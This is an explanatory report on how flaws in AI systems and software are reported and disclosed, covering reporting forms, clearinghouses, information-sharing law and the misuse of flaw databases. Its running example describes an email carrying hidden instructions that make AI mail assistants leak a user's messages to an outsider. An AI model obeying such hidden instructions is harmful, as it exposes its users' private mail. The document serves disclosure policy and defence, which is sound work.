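FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intent use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the student tested only her own mailbox, she answers no, yes and no, which makes her report a vulnerability report. Answering yes to the first two would make it a security incident. Answering yes to the third would stop the normal process and direct her to the appropriate authorities.

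If she had also sent the email to her classmate, she would have to decide whether reading one private message counts as harm, and answering yes would put her own conduct on record. During the consultation, the designers changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the old wording implied that the reporter was admitting wrongdoing. The new label is less alarming, but a prosecutor could still read the description under it.

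Next she fills in the six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the affected system, the kind of flaw, a description, its effects and the time. Her contact details are optional but encouraged, so that engineers can ask questions. The longer version of the form has up to 30 fields and hides those that don't apply to her case. There she can explain how to reproduce the leak, attach evidence and state when she plans to publish. If she doesn't know which version of a model she tested, she can answer "unknown".

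FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report, a file in which each piece of information has a standard label. A company's software can pick out the product and the type of flaw without an employee retyping them, and FLARE-AI can convert the file into the format that CERT/CC uses. The student can download the file and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list. FLARE-AI preselects the developers of the products she named and suggests coordinators and databases. In the full design, the developers would receive the technical details and the incident databases would receive only the public information, so she could notify both without breaking an embargo.

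FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, so it has no collection of unfixed flaws to steal. This also means it cannot compare a new report with earlier ones. Security researchers warned the designers that a service like this could fill up with near-copies of the same report, each with a slightly different prompt. They suggested software that recognises reports with similar meaning, but that software needs stored reports to compare against. Without them, each recipient has to sort out the duplicates.

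FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when the team released it on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues said it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and that they were working on further connections. Carnegie Mellon lists VINCE among the systems that FLARE-AI connects to, so the student could use FLARE-AI to report to CERT/CC. She would still have to send the file herself to any company not yet connected. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Carnegie Mellon reported how many people had filed reports or how many flaws companies had fixed as a result.

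Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave this to future research. In their early trials, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and the team then clarified confusing terms and added missing options. These trials show that the form became easier to use, but they cannot show whether people who now post jailbreaks on social media would use it instead, because the participants had agreed to fill it in.

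### The proposal for a coordination centre

FLARE-AI carries out part of a plan that Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed in the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The plan calls for a standard flaw report, broader bounties, legal protection for researchers and a Disclosure Coordination Center. Longpre and Appel summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The standard report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. When the flaw lies in a model's answers, the finder would also state how often it appears. The student, for example, might report that her email caused messages to leak in 7 of 20 attempts, rather than that it "works". Engineers could then judge how many attempts to make before concluding that they could not reproduce the flaw.

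The proposed flaw bounties would work like bug bounties but also reward reports about safety and trustworthiness, which most existing programmes exclude. For example, a finder could earn money for showing that a hiring tool treats one group unfairly. Developers would need a convincing way to settle disputes over fairness before offering to pay for such reports.

The Disclosure Coordination Center would receive standard reports and route them to everyone who could help, including companies that supply data or host models. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes it as a kind of public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. At the time, the research team was discussing a pilot with possible partners.

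FLARE-AI provides the standard report and routes it, but it does not keep a record of repairs as the centre would. If one of the companies ignored the student's report, a centre could show that the company had known about the flaw for six months, whereas with a router she would have to publicise this herself. However, the centre would need staff, money and protection against theft, which a router largely avoids. Recent US federal initiatives call for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, and Carnegie Mellon expects FLARE-AI and CERT/CC to be part of that reporting chain.

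### Short forms and useful reports

The forms in the FLARE-AI survey ranged from 7 fields on OpenAI's bug bounty form to 53 on MITRE's. Researchers who file reports wanted short forms and warned that long ones would discourage reporting. Recipients wanted more detail, because they would otherwise have to write back and ask for it.

Longer forms do not always cover more kinds of useful information. Longpre and colleagues found that MITRE's 53 fields covered 19 kinds, while the 29 fields in the OECD's format covered 21. FLARE-AI's form, which has between 17 and 30 fields, covered 22, although the same researchers designed FLARE-AI. A form can thus be shorter without losing much if it includes the right questions and hides the irrelevant ones.

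Nearly all of AVID's early submitters disliked filling in the many fields of its form, so AVID now has an AI tool that reads a web page and drafts a structured report from it. The tool works well when someone has already published a good account of the flaw, but it can't supply details the page omits, such as the model version or the number of failed attempts.

When reports are easy to file, good ones can also get lost among bad ones. The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, citing the Financial Times, describes how Apple limited the number of reports each researcher could submit after a flood of poor AI-written ones. The limit stopped Bynario, an Italian start-up, from reporting a serious flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple later contacted the company. A shared database with a short form and no checks could have the same problem, and each bad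 report would waste the time of several recipients.

### Open and restricted access

Operators can reconcile openness with secrecy by disclosing different kinds of flaws differently. Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this in its own publications. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* classifies a flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause concrete harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. Transluce generally tells the developer about such flaws before telling the public. It places most problems with model behaviour in a separate category.

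In the case of the student's email, the policy's last condition makes better sense if "fix" includes changes to the product around the model. No known repair makes a language model ignore every hidden instruction, but the companies could require the assistant to ask its user before sending mail to a new address. That would be a specific fix for the theft, though not for the model's underlying tendency to follow hidden instructions. Under a stricter reading, the flaw might not count as a security vulnerability, which would be strange because thieves can exploit an unfixable flaw for longer.

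Restricting access can also leave out small firms that need warnings. A firm that builds its product on someone else's model may need a warning as badly as the model's developer does, yet it may not belong to any exchange. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their own design, since large companies can more easily afford to connect their systems to machine-readable reports. Open catalogues serve small firms better, but only once a flaw has been published.

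A single report can pass through several of these systems. The student could write it in FLARE-AI and send it to CERT/CC, which would deal with the companies during the embargo and request a CVE number. After publication, AVID could import the entry from the National Vulnerability Database, and firms that had never heard of the student could find it. This sequence fails if the flaw doesn't qualify for a CVE number, as can happen with model behaviour. McGregor counts more than 100 organisations already collecting vulnerabilities, incidents or related information, and favours many databases that share their data over a single one.

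### Neutral hosts and developers' own programmes

A developer that runs its own reporting programme can check its internal logs, pay the finder and repair the product. But it also decides whether its own product is flawed, and it has little commercial reason to tell competitors what it learns. A neutral host can compare products from different companies and publish a finding that one of them dislikes, but it depends on those companies to make the repairs.

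The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed is one way to take that decision away from the developer. In 2024, organisers tried the scheme, including the panel, at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the event showed structured outside testing is feasible at scale. It did not test whether a company would accept a costly ruling against one of its main products.

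The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) also recommends neutral governance, with no single vendor or part of the industry controlling the findings. The process would apply equally to open and proprietary systems. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the first draft, then opened it to public comment. Companies with products at stake are well placed to know which records an investigator needs. They also have an interest in how the rules define a reportable failure, so comments from independent researchers and customers matter most on that definition.

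One of MITRE's case studies shows how an unresolved dispute over a flaw can leave people open to attack. Ray is software for running AI workloads across many computers, and one of its interfaces did not check whether the person sending it a job had permission. Colter and colleagues explain that security scans left this weakness out because of a dispute over whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Attackers used it for seven months to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. An estimate put the cost of the hijacked machines and computing time at almost $1 billion. A neutral host could have ruled on the dispute or shown customers both sides, but this would have protected customers only if the makers of their scanning tools had included the flaw.

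## Government clearinghouses and the growing volume of reports

The staff of a catalogue such as AVID accept records and let readers search them, while clearinghouse staff check whether each report is true, merge duplicates, rank the remaining reports by urgency and send each one to people who can fix the flaw. CERT/CC has long done this work case by case. In July 2026 the US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to do it for far more reports.

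Gold Eagle, officially described as an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", handles software flaws that people find with the help of AI. It was not set up to collect flaws in AI models, though that description might suggest it was.

### How Gold Eagle works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the Secretary of War (through the National Security Agency) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would coordinate scanning so that two teams do not search the same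 program for the same bugs. It would also find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which repairs matter most and help distribute them.

The White House (2026) announced the launch on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. Treasury leads the programme, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that this is partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that searches software for vulnerabilities. CISA supplies the software and the disclosure process. The Department of War helps manage the clearinghouse and sponsors Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC.

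Slides in the Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describe how CISA's analysts process reports manually. An analyst first checks that no CVE entry or earlier case covers the flaw, then opens a case and puts the finder in touch with the developer. The developer is asked to confirm the claim, and a laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary.

Gold Eagle, which CISA released in August 2026, automates the first part of this work. It takes in reports generated with AI, checks them and removes duplicates (ExecutiveGov, 2026). Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure open cases in VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC built, and the usual process follows. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private disclosure programmes and does not replace them.

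Someone who finds a flaw without AI should report it directly to VINCE, according to CISA guidance quoted in a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. According to the same analysis, companies should report ongoing attacks through existing incident channels. The table applies these rules to some of the cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Does it fit Gold Eagle? | Likelier destination |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool finds a bug like the one in ChromaDB | Yes | Gold Eagle, then VINCE |
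| The student finds by hand that her email makes three assistants leak messages | Probably not | VINCE |
| A thief uses her email to steal a stranger's messages | No | Incident-reporting channels |
| A user finds a jailbreak | Probably not | The model's developer |
| Applicants find that a hiring tool marks them down | No | The AI Incident Database |

Much of Gold Eagle's design would be hard to reuse for flaws in AI models. These flaws may appear in only some attempts, are hard to tell apart and often have no complete fix. A clearinghouse for them would have to run each test many times, compare reports by the effects they describe, and send out temporary safeguards as well as patches.

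### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Reports of software flaws were growing quickly before Gold Eagle opened. In February, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast that the CVE programme would publish 59,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, and at mid-year it raised the figure to about 66,000, according to GitLab's *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026). The count had passed the higher figure by 18 September. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reported that experts at a security conference earlier in the year had warned that the CVE system was buckling, and that one panel had called it "weirdly fragile".

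In April 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, began adding context to only some of the entries in its National Vulnerability Database instead of analysing them all. This context helps security teams judge how serious a vulnerability is and whether it affects them. Without it, readers depend more on whoever assigned the CVE number, which is often the company that made the faulty product. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, blamed the change on lower federal staffing and funding.

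Repairs have not kept pace with reports. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, writes in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that Anthropic had reported nearly 1,600 valid bugs to software developers, who had fixed 97 of them, or about 6%. She adds that Anthropic had not kept its public record of these repairs up to date, so the true number may have been higher. Even so, an AI company can find bugs in other people's software much faster than the volunteers who maintain it can fix them.

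Organisations are also slow to install fixes that already exist. GitLab, which sells tools for this problem, cites a Verizon report on vulnerabilities that attackers were already using. The median time to patch one was 43 days, up from 32, and organisations had completely fixed only 26% of them.

Jay Gazlay, a senior vulnerability official at CISA, said in October that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", as MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reported. He wants proof that an attacker can exploit a flaw before he tells anyone to act, and he advises agencies to start with systems that face the internet. On this view, a low repair rate matters less if the repaired bugs are the dangerous ones, and a clearinghouse is useful when it identifies those bugs.

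This kind of proof may be easy to supply for flaws in AI systems. If the student can show that her email makes a current product leak real messages, and how often, an official has most of what he needs. A report that a model sometimes gives biased answers would be much harder to rank by Gazlay's test, because nobody is exploiting anything.

### The case for Gold Eagle and the doubts

Officials argue that only a coordinated effort can match the speed of AI. On the launch press call, a senior White House official said that engineers from industry and government would work together to confirm, rank and fix vulnerabilities, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official added that administrators were still building a way to distribute the findings without leaks. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring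 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Bob Costello, a former CISA chief information officer, said that sharing could help local governments and other small operators most, because they may lack the resources to find and assess vulnerabilities themselves.

Government agencies also know things that software companies don't, such as which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are currently targeting. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that warning people about a vulnerability and telling them what to do is an important job for government.

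Moussouris agrees that a clearinghouse could help if it checked reports before they reached overworked developers, but she doubts several parts of the plan. Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants, and other researchers will keep scanning what they like. She also told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC lacked the funds for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Automating the first checks would then move the backlog to the next stage. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly says in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that coordination does not create the engineers needed to install fixes.

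Another objection, from Moussouris, is that a central body cannot set one order of repairs that is right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She is right about the final order, which depends on the systems each organisation runs. But some of the facts behind it are the same for everyone, including whether attackers are already using a flaw and whether a fix works. A clearinghouse could establish those facts once and leave the ranking to each organisation.

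Critics also question who is in charge. Moussouris said researchers and developers have decades of trust in CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, while Treasury has neither. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, would rather restore CISA's lost staff, and sees no need for a new government body because he thinks private companies are doing the job well. Companies and foundations started three overlapping efforts within weeks of Gold Eagle's launch. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates disclosure for open-source software, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Some of the critics have interests of their own, since Lorenc's company runs Athena and Moussouris advises organisations on disclosure. But anyone can check their point about capacity by counting analysts and measuring waiting times.

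The government has published little that would allow such a check. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration had not named the participating companies, although Anthropic had said it would join. On 28 October Gazlay said that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them, but he gave no figures for reports handled or vulnerabilities fixed. Moussouris had urged the government to record repair rates and times before the programme started, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it helped. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who presented Gold Eagle to the press, has since lost his post. According to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*, Trump fired him for lacking cybersecurity credentials.

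### The proposed AI-ISAC

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is an organisation through which companies in one sector warn each other about threats. Banks and electricity companies have had them for years. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure.

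Such a centre would suit the student's discovery better than Gold Eagle would. A bank that noticed thieves sending hidden instructions to its email assistant could warn hospitals and power companies that used similar assistants, even before anyone had a fix. Executive Order 14409, issued almost a year after the plan, provides for the software clearinghouse but does not mention the AI-ISAC.

### Legal protection for companies that share

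A company that tells a competitor or the government about an attack takes a legal risk. Customers could sue over what it discloses, a regulator could use the information against it, and cooperation between competitors can raise antitrust questions. In the United States, the main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lawyers call CISA 2015. Senator Gary Peters has accused Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, of confusing it with the agency CISA.

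Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the act lets companies voluntarily share signs of an attack, and measures against it, with each other and with the federal government. Companies that share in the approved way are protected from lawsuits and antitrust liability, and what they share is exempt from federal and state disclosure rules. In return, they must remove personal information. The act covers the sharing of information, so it would not excuse an unauthorised test that produced it.

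Congress gave the act a ten-year life, and since then has renewed it for only months at a time.

| Date | What happened to the protections |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Congress passes the act with a ten-year limit |
| 30 September 2025 | The protections expire |
| Late 2025 | Congress revives them in a short-term funding law |
| 30 January 2026 | They expire again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs a renewal to 30 September |
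| Autumn 2026 | Congress extends them to 11 December 2026 |

The cyber information-sharing law's protections, due to lapse on 30 September 2026, were extended for only ten weeks. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that the extension was part of a bill to keep the government open until after the midterm elections. At the start of December, a further funding extension looked likely. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that the White House had suggested one running to 31 March, and Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26* reported that Representative Joe Courtney also expected an extension into March. Earlier funding bills extended the cyber law, so the next one may too, though neither of these two reports mentions the law.

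A longer renewal has support in both parties. Paul has blocked it because he wants an amendment that would bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He will lose the committee chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January. The act could also be renewed through the annual defence bill, the House version of which would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reported that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders in November to keep that provision.

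Experts disagree about how much a lapse in the protections would matter. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies may be less willing to share information and that the market for some security services could collapse. Daniel, whose members share this kind of information every day, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" under the short-term renewals, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His experience is better evidence about brief gaps than about a permanent lapse, because his members could expect Congress to restore the protections.

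Gold Eagle depends on the act more than most programmes do. The senior official on the July press call said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the act were not renewed. The National Law Review (2026) noted in July that the administration had not explained to prospective participants what confidentiality would apply to reports or whether regulators could use them. In August Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that this could make companies hesitate, especially over a vulnerability with no fix. The law firm writing on Mondaq suggested that contracts with participants might fill gaps in the act.

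The rules for federally funded research centres generally bar Carnegie Mellon's institute from competing with private industry and require it to avoid conflicts of interest. These rules help keep a company's secrets from its rivals, but they do not by themselves prevent a government agency from using a report against the company that filed it.

The act fits flaws in AI systems less well than flaws in software, and its text does not specifically address AI. Daniel believes that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but he would like Congress to add matters such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. The student's email would probably qualify as a sign of an attack once a thief had used it. A record of the hiring tool's unfair scores probably would not, because no attacker is involved. A company that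 shared such a record with its competitors could end up giving evidence to the applicants' lawyers, with no protection under the act.

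## How a flaw database could be misused

A law such as CISA 2015 can make companies more willing to share flaw records, but anyone who obtains a record can use it to plan an attack. Attackers can read a database's published entries and break in to steal the unpublished ones. An employee with access can take reports for personal gain. A government can require companies to hand over reports and then use them for its own hacking. People can also file false reports, which waste the operators' time or lead readers to act on false information.

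### Attackers who read published entries

About 70% of websites whose server software is known run on the programming language PHP. In August 2026, researchers working with AI tools found two critical flaws in it, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. The PHP project released a fix on 21 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* gives figures from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to use the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The count later reached millions.

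These figures are a poor guide to harm, because an attempt takes almost no effort. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose owners had left the control panel open to the internet. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told the magazine that he had seen no sign of mass exploitation, though earlier break-ins might still come to light. Attacking a live PHP server proved harder than demonstrating the flaws. The student's email would be easier to misuse, because thieves could simply copy the text.

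### Theft of unpublished reports

A private store of reports is more useful to an attacker than a public catalogue, because users have had no chance to guard against the flaws in it. In September 2015 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, announced that someone had stolen security reports from Bugzilla, its bug tracker. Most of Bugzilla is public, but only certain users can read security reports. According to Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015), one of these users had apparently used the same password on another website, which was then breached. The attacker had access from at least September 2014, and possibly from a year earlier.

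The attacker opened 185 private reports. Of these, 110 were not about software security, 22 described minor security flaws and 53 described severe ones. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the severe flaws when the attacker read about them. It fixed seven of the other ten within 36 days, but the last three stayed open for 131, 157 and 335 days. Someone used one of the ten to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a news site in Russia. Mozilla found no sign that anyone had exploited the rest.

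The damage from a theft like this depends on how many unfixed flaws the database contains. Mozilla publishes security bugs once they are no longer dangerous, so it has fewer to keep secret. This would be harder with a database of AI flaws, because many flaws in models have no complete fix and could stay private for years.

Microsoft had a similar theft in 2013 and did not tell the public. Reuters' *Microsoft responded quietly after detecting secret database hack* (2017) relied on five former employees, who said that a skilled hacking group broke into the company's internal bug database. The database described critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other widely used software, and little more than a password protected it. The former employees said Microsoft probably fixed the flaws within months.

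Microsoft then tried to find out whether anyone had used the stolen information by comparing the dates of attacks on other organisations with the dates when bugs entered the database and when patches came out. The former employees said that attackers had used some of the bugs, but that the study concluded they could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the five thought the study had too little data to be conclusive. It relied on automatic crash reports, and most sophisticated attacks do not cause crashes. The operator of an AI flaw database would face the same uncertainty, since several people can find the same flaw independently.

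### Insiders

An employee who sorted incoming reports at the bug bounty company HackerOne had access to customers' vulnerability reports between 4 April and 23 June 2022. The employee copied some of them and, under a false identity, offered the same flaws directly to the customers, hoping to collect a second reward. The Stack (2022) reported that the employee contacted seven customers. Vumetric's *Rogue HackerOne employee steals bug reports to sell on the side* (2022) reported that a handful of these approaches led to payments.

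Companies expect duplicate reports because researchers often find the same flaw, but HackerOne learned of this on 22 June from a customer who doubted that a duplicate was genuine. HackerOne then identified the employee and cut off access within 24 hours, according to The Hacker News (2022), and used its access logs to work out which programmes the employee had touched. Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people's bounties* (2022) reported that nobody was believed to have exploited the flaws. The outcome could have been much worse if the employee had sold the reports to criminals, who would not have contacted the customers.

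An insider who steals reports from an AI flaw database might be harder to catch. Many people write slightly different prompts with the same effect, so a customer would have less reason to suspect that a near-copy came from a stolen report.

### Governments that require reports

A company that does business in China must report a flaw in its products to the country's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. The rule took effect in September 2021, and Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, lists it as still in force. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the report must name the product, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical characteristics and likely harm. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They may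 not publish code that shows how to exploit it.

*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an analysis for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces where these reports go next. The ministry must share them with China's national emergency response team, which runs its own database. The organisations that receive data from that database include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service; Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hack of the US insurer Anthem; and a university research centre that works on both attack and defence.

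Cary and Del Rosso base their argument on who has access to the reports and on the earlier record of a second database, which the Ministry of State Security runs itself. They did not observe an agency using a particular report. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found statistical evidence that the second database delayed publishing serious flaws, probably so that the ministry's hackers could use them first. The ministry then wiped the historical data from the site. The ministry requires 151 partner companies to supply flaws, and Cary and Del Rosso calculate from the membership rules that it receives at least 1,955 a year, of which at least 141 are critical.

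The public learned of fewer flaws after the rule took effect. The national response team published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the government was receiving reports that manufacturers never saw. At least one foreign company told them that it filed its own flaws with the ministry but received no reports from others. The Tribune's *What the PHP flaws tell us about China's cyber defence environment* (2026) reports that about 1,400 flaws appeared in Chinese databases before public disclosure.

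The Chinese rule could also help defenders. If security companies can read the ministry's reports, they can update their products to detect an attack before a patch exists. US companies usually cannot do this until a flaw is public. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that security companies have such access.

Governments can also collect flaws without a reporting rule. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* describes how the US National Security Agency bought undisclosed flaws and kept them secret on the theory that no other country knew of them. Someone stole and published some of the agency's hacking tools, and attackers used them in the 2017 WannaCry attacks, which hit British hospitals. The agency had bought or found the flaws it held, while China's ministry gets many of its flaws from companies trying to repair their own products.

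China has extended this system to AI. According to a newswire item on Webull, a state research academy opened a vulnerability database for AI products on 12 December 2025, under the ministry's guidance. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the Chinese AI company Z.ai removed its public list of flaws that its model had found in software, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

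Suppose one of the student's three companies does business in China and the rule covers her discovery. Once she tells that company, it has 48 hours to inform the ministry, even if the other two don't have a fix yet. Sending one report to all three through a router such as FLARE-AI would warn them sooner, but it would also start the 48-hour period.

The European Union requires reports of far fewer flaws. From 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and a final one within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Under the act, manufacturers submit reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reports go to ENISA and to a national response team, which shares them with its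 counterparts in other member states but can delay doing so on security grounds.

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Discovery of a flaw | Evidence that attackers are exploiting it | No general duty |
| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Who receives it | The industry ministry | A national response team and ENISA | Whoever the finder chooses |

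The student's test on her own mailbox would not trigger the European reporting duty, because no attacker was involved. If a thief used the same email to attack strangers, a company covered by the act would have to report it. Every flaw that companies must report to the platform is already known to at least one attacker, so a leak would reveal less than one from China's ministry. But these are also the flaws that other attackers would most like to learn about, and many would have no fix when first reported. ENISA and the national teams will have to protect the platform at least as well as Mozilla has protected Bugzilla since 2015.

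### False reports

Worthless reports can delay good ones. Apple limited submissions to stop poor AI-written reports, and the limit held up a serious one. Even honest automated searches create work for maintainers. *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), from the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, describes maintainers sorting AI-generated findings into security problems, ordinary bugs and invalid reports.

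An inaccurate report can also make people act. On 20 October 2026, a self-employed consultant posted on the forum Hacker News that two PHP flaws with the maximum severity score of 10.0 were about to become public. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reported that the PHP team had scored them 9.2. Organisations across the world, including French public administrations and the University of Vienna, took websites offline to wait for the patch. The consultant was right about the main point and apologised for the disruption. A convincing false report might have caused some of the same disruption, since readers could not yet check the details.

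False reports about AI models are especially hard to refute. Suppose a company's rival reports a prompt that supposedly makes the company's assistant leak messages once in every hundred attempts. An engineer would need about 300 failed attempts to be fairly confident that the claim is false, so a hundred such reports would require 30,000 tests. The database's operators could ask the reporter for a log of successful attempts, but a determined liar could fake the log.

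### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Supporters of secrecy argue that publishing a flaw helps attackers more than defenders. This is true only if attackers do not already know about the flaw, they would exploit it before a fix exists, and secrecy does not delay the fix.

Attackers may already know about a flaw because they can find it themselves. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* reports that separate teams found the PHP flaws. The security company Calif reported a way to exploit PHP on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI independently traced the problem to the same cause. Another company, Wiz, began investigating on 19 August and reported its findings on 24 August. On 17 October, four days before the fix, Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws against decoy servers it runs to observe attackers. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned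 of the flaws, which could have been through a leak or another independent discovery.

Secrecy about a flaw fails once someone else finds it. If other people find a given flaw at a steady rate of r per month, the probability that secrecy has failed after t months is 1 - e^(-rt). If r is 0.05, roughly a 5% chance each month, that probability is about 14% after 3 months and 45% after 12. The table also includes rates ten times lower and ten times higher, along with CERT/CC's usual embargo of 45 days.

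| Rediscovery rate per month | 45 days | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1% | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 7% | 14% | 45% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 78% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The lowest rate roughly matches a 2017 estimate by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND that outsiders would find 5.7% of a stock of secret software flaws within a year. In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently at least twice within a year, or a monthly rate of 0.014 to 0.019. Both estimates predate the AI tools that now search code for flaws. The PHP discoveries suggest that the rate may be much higher for flaws these tools can find, but one famous case is not enough to estimate it.

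The calculation counts any rediscovery as a failure, even when the second finder is honest. If only one finder in five were an attacker, a rate of 0.05 would become 0.01 for attackers, and the chance that an attacker would find the flaw within a year would fall from 45% to 11%. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. A new AI model could expose many old flaws in the same week, including some that had gone undetected for a decade.

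Many attackers act before a fix exists. Che cites a figure from Google's incident response team that attackers start exploiting a new vulnerability an average of seven days before its patch comes out. This average can include only flaws that attackers exploited, so it leaves out the many they ignored. But it shows that attackers often knew about a flaw while it was still secret, when defenders who had not heard of it could do nothing.

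Flaws remain dangerous after a fix is released because many organisations are slow to install it. Cary and Del Rosso cite an older figure from the security company Mandiant that developers took about nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019. Organisations can take far longer to install the patch. Che reports data from Censys, which scans the internet, showing that a week after the PHP fix came out, organisations had patched just over a quarter of exposed services in the United States and 4% in China. An embargo that ends when the fix is ready therefore leaves most users exposed on the day of publication, though they can then start to protect themselves.

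Secrecy can also delay the fix. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation found one of the two flaws in 2024 but stalled for months. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that the team did not at first think the problem was serious, and repeatedly changed its mind about how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. After Calif reported the flaw in August 2026, the team produced a fix in about ten weeks.

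This comparison does not prove that secrecy caused the delay. Calif had shown that an attacker could use the flaw, which made it urgent, and the foundation blamed a lack of money for security work. But while only a few maintainers knew about the flaw, nobody outside could press them to finish the repair or offer to pay for it. Mozilla's 335-day gap also happened in private. Che writes that hackers in the 1990s published flaws because companies ignored or threatened people who reported them privately, and that coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise.

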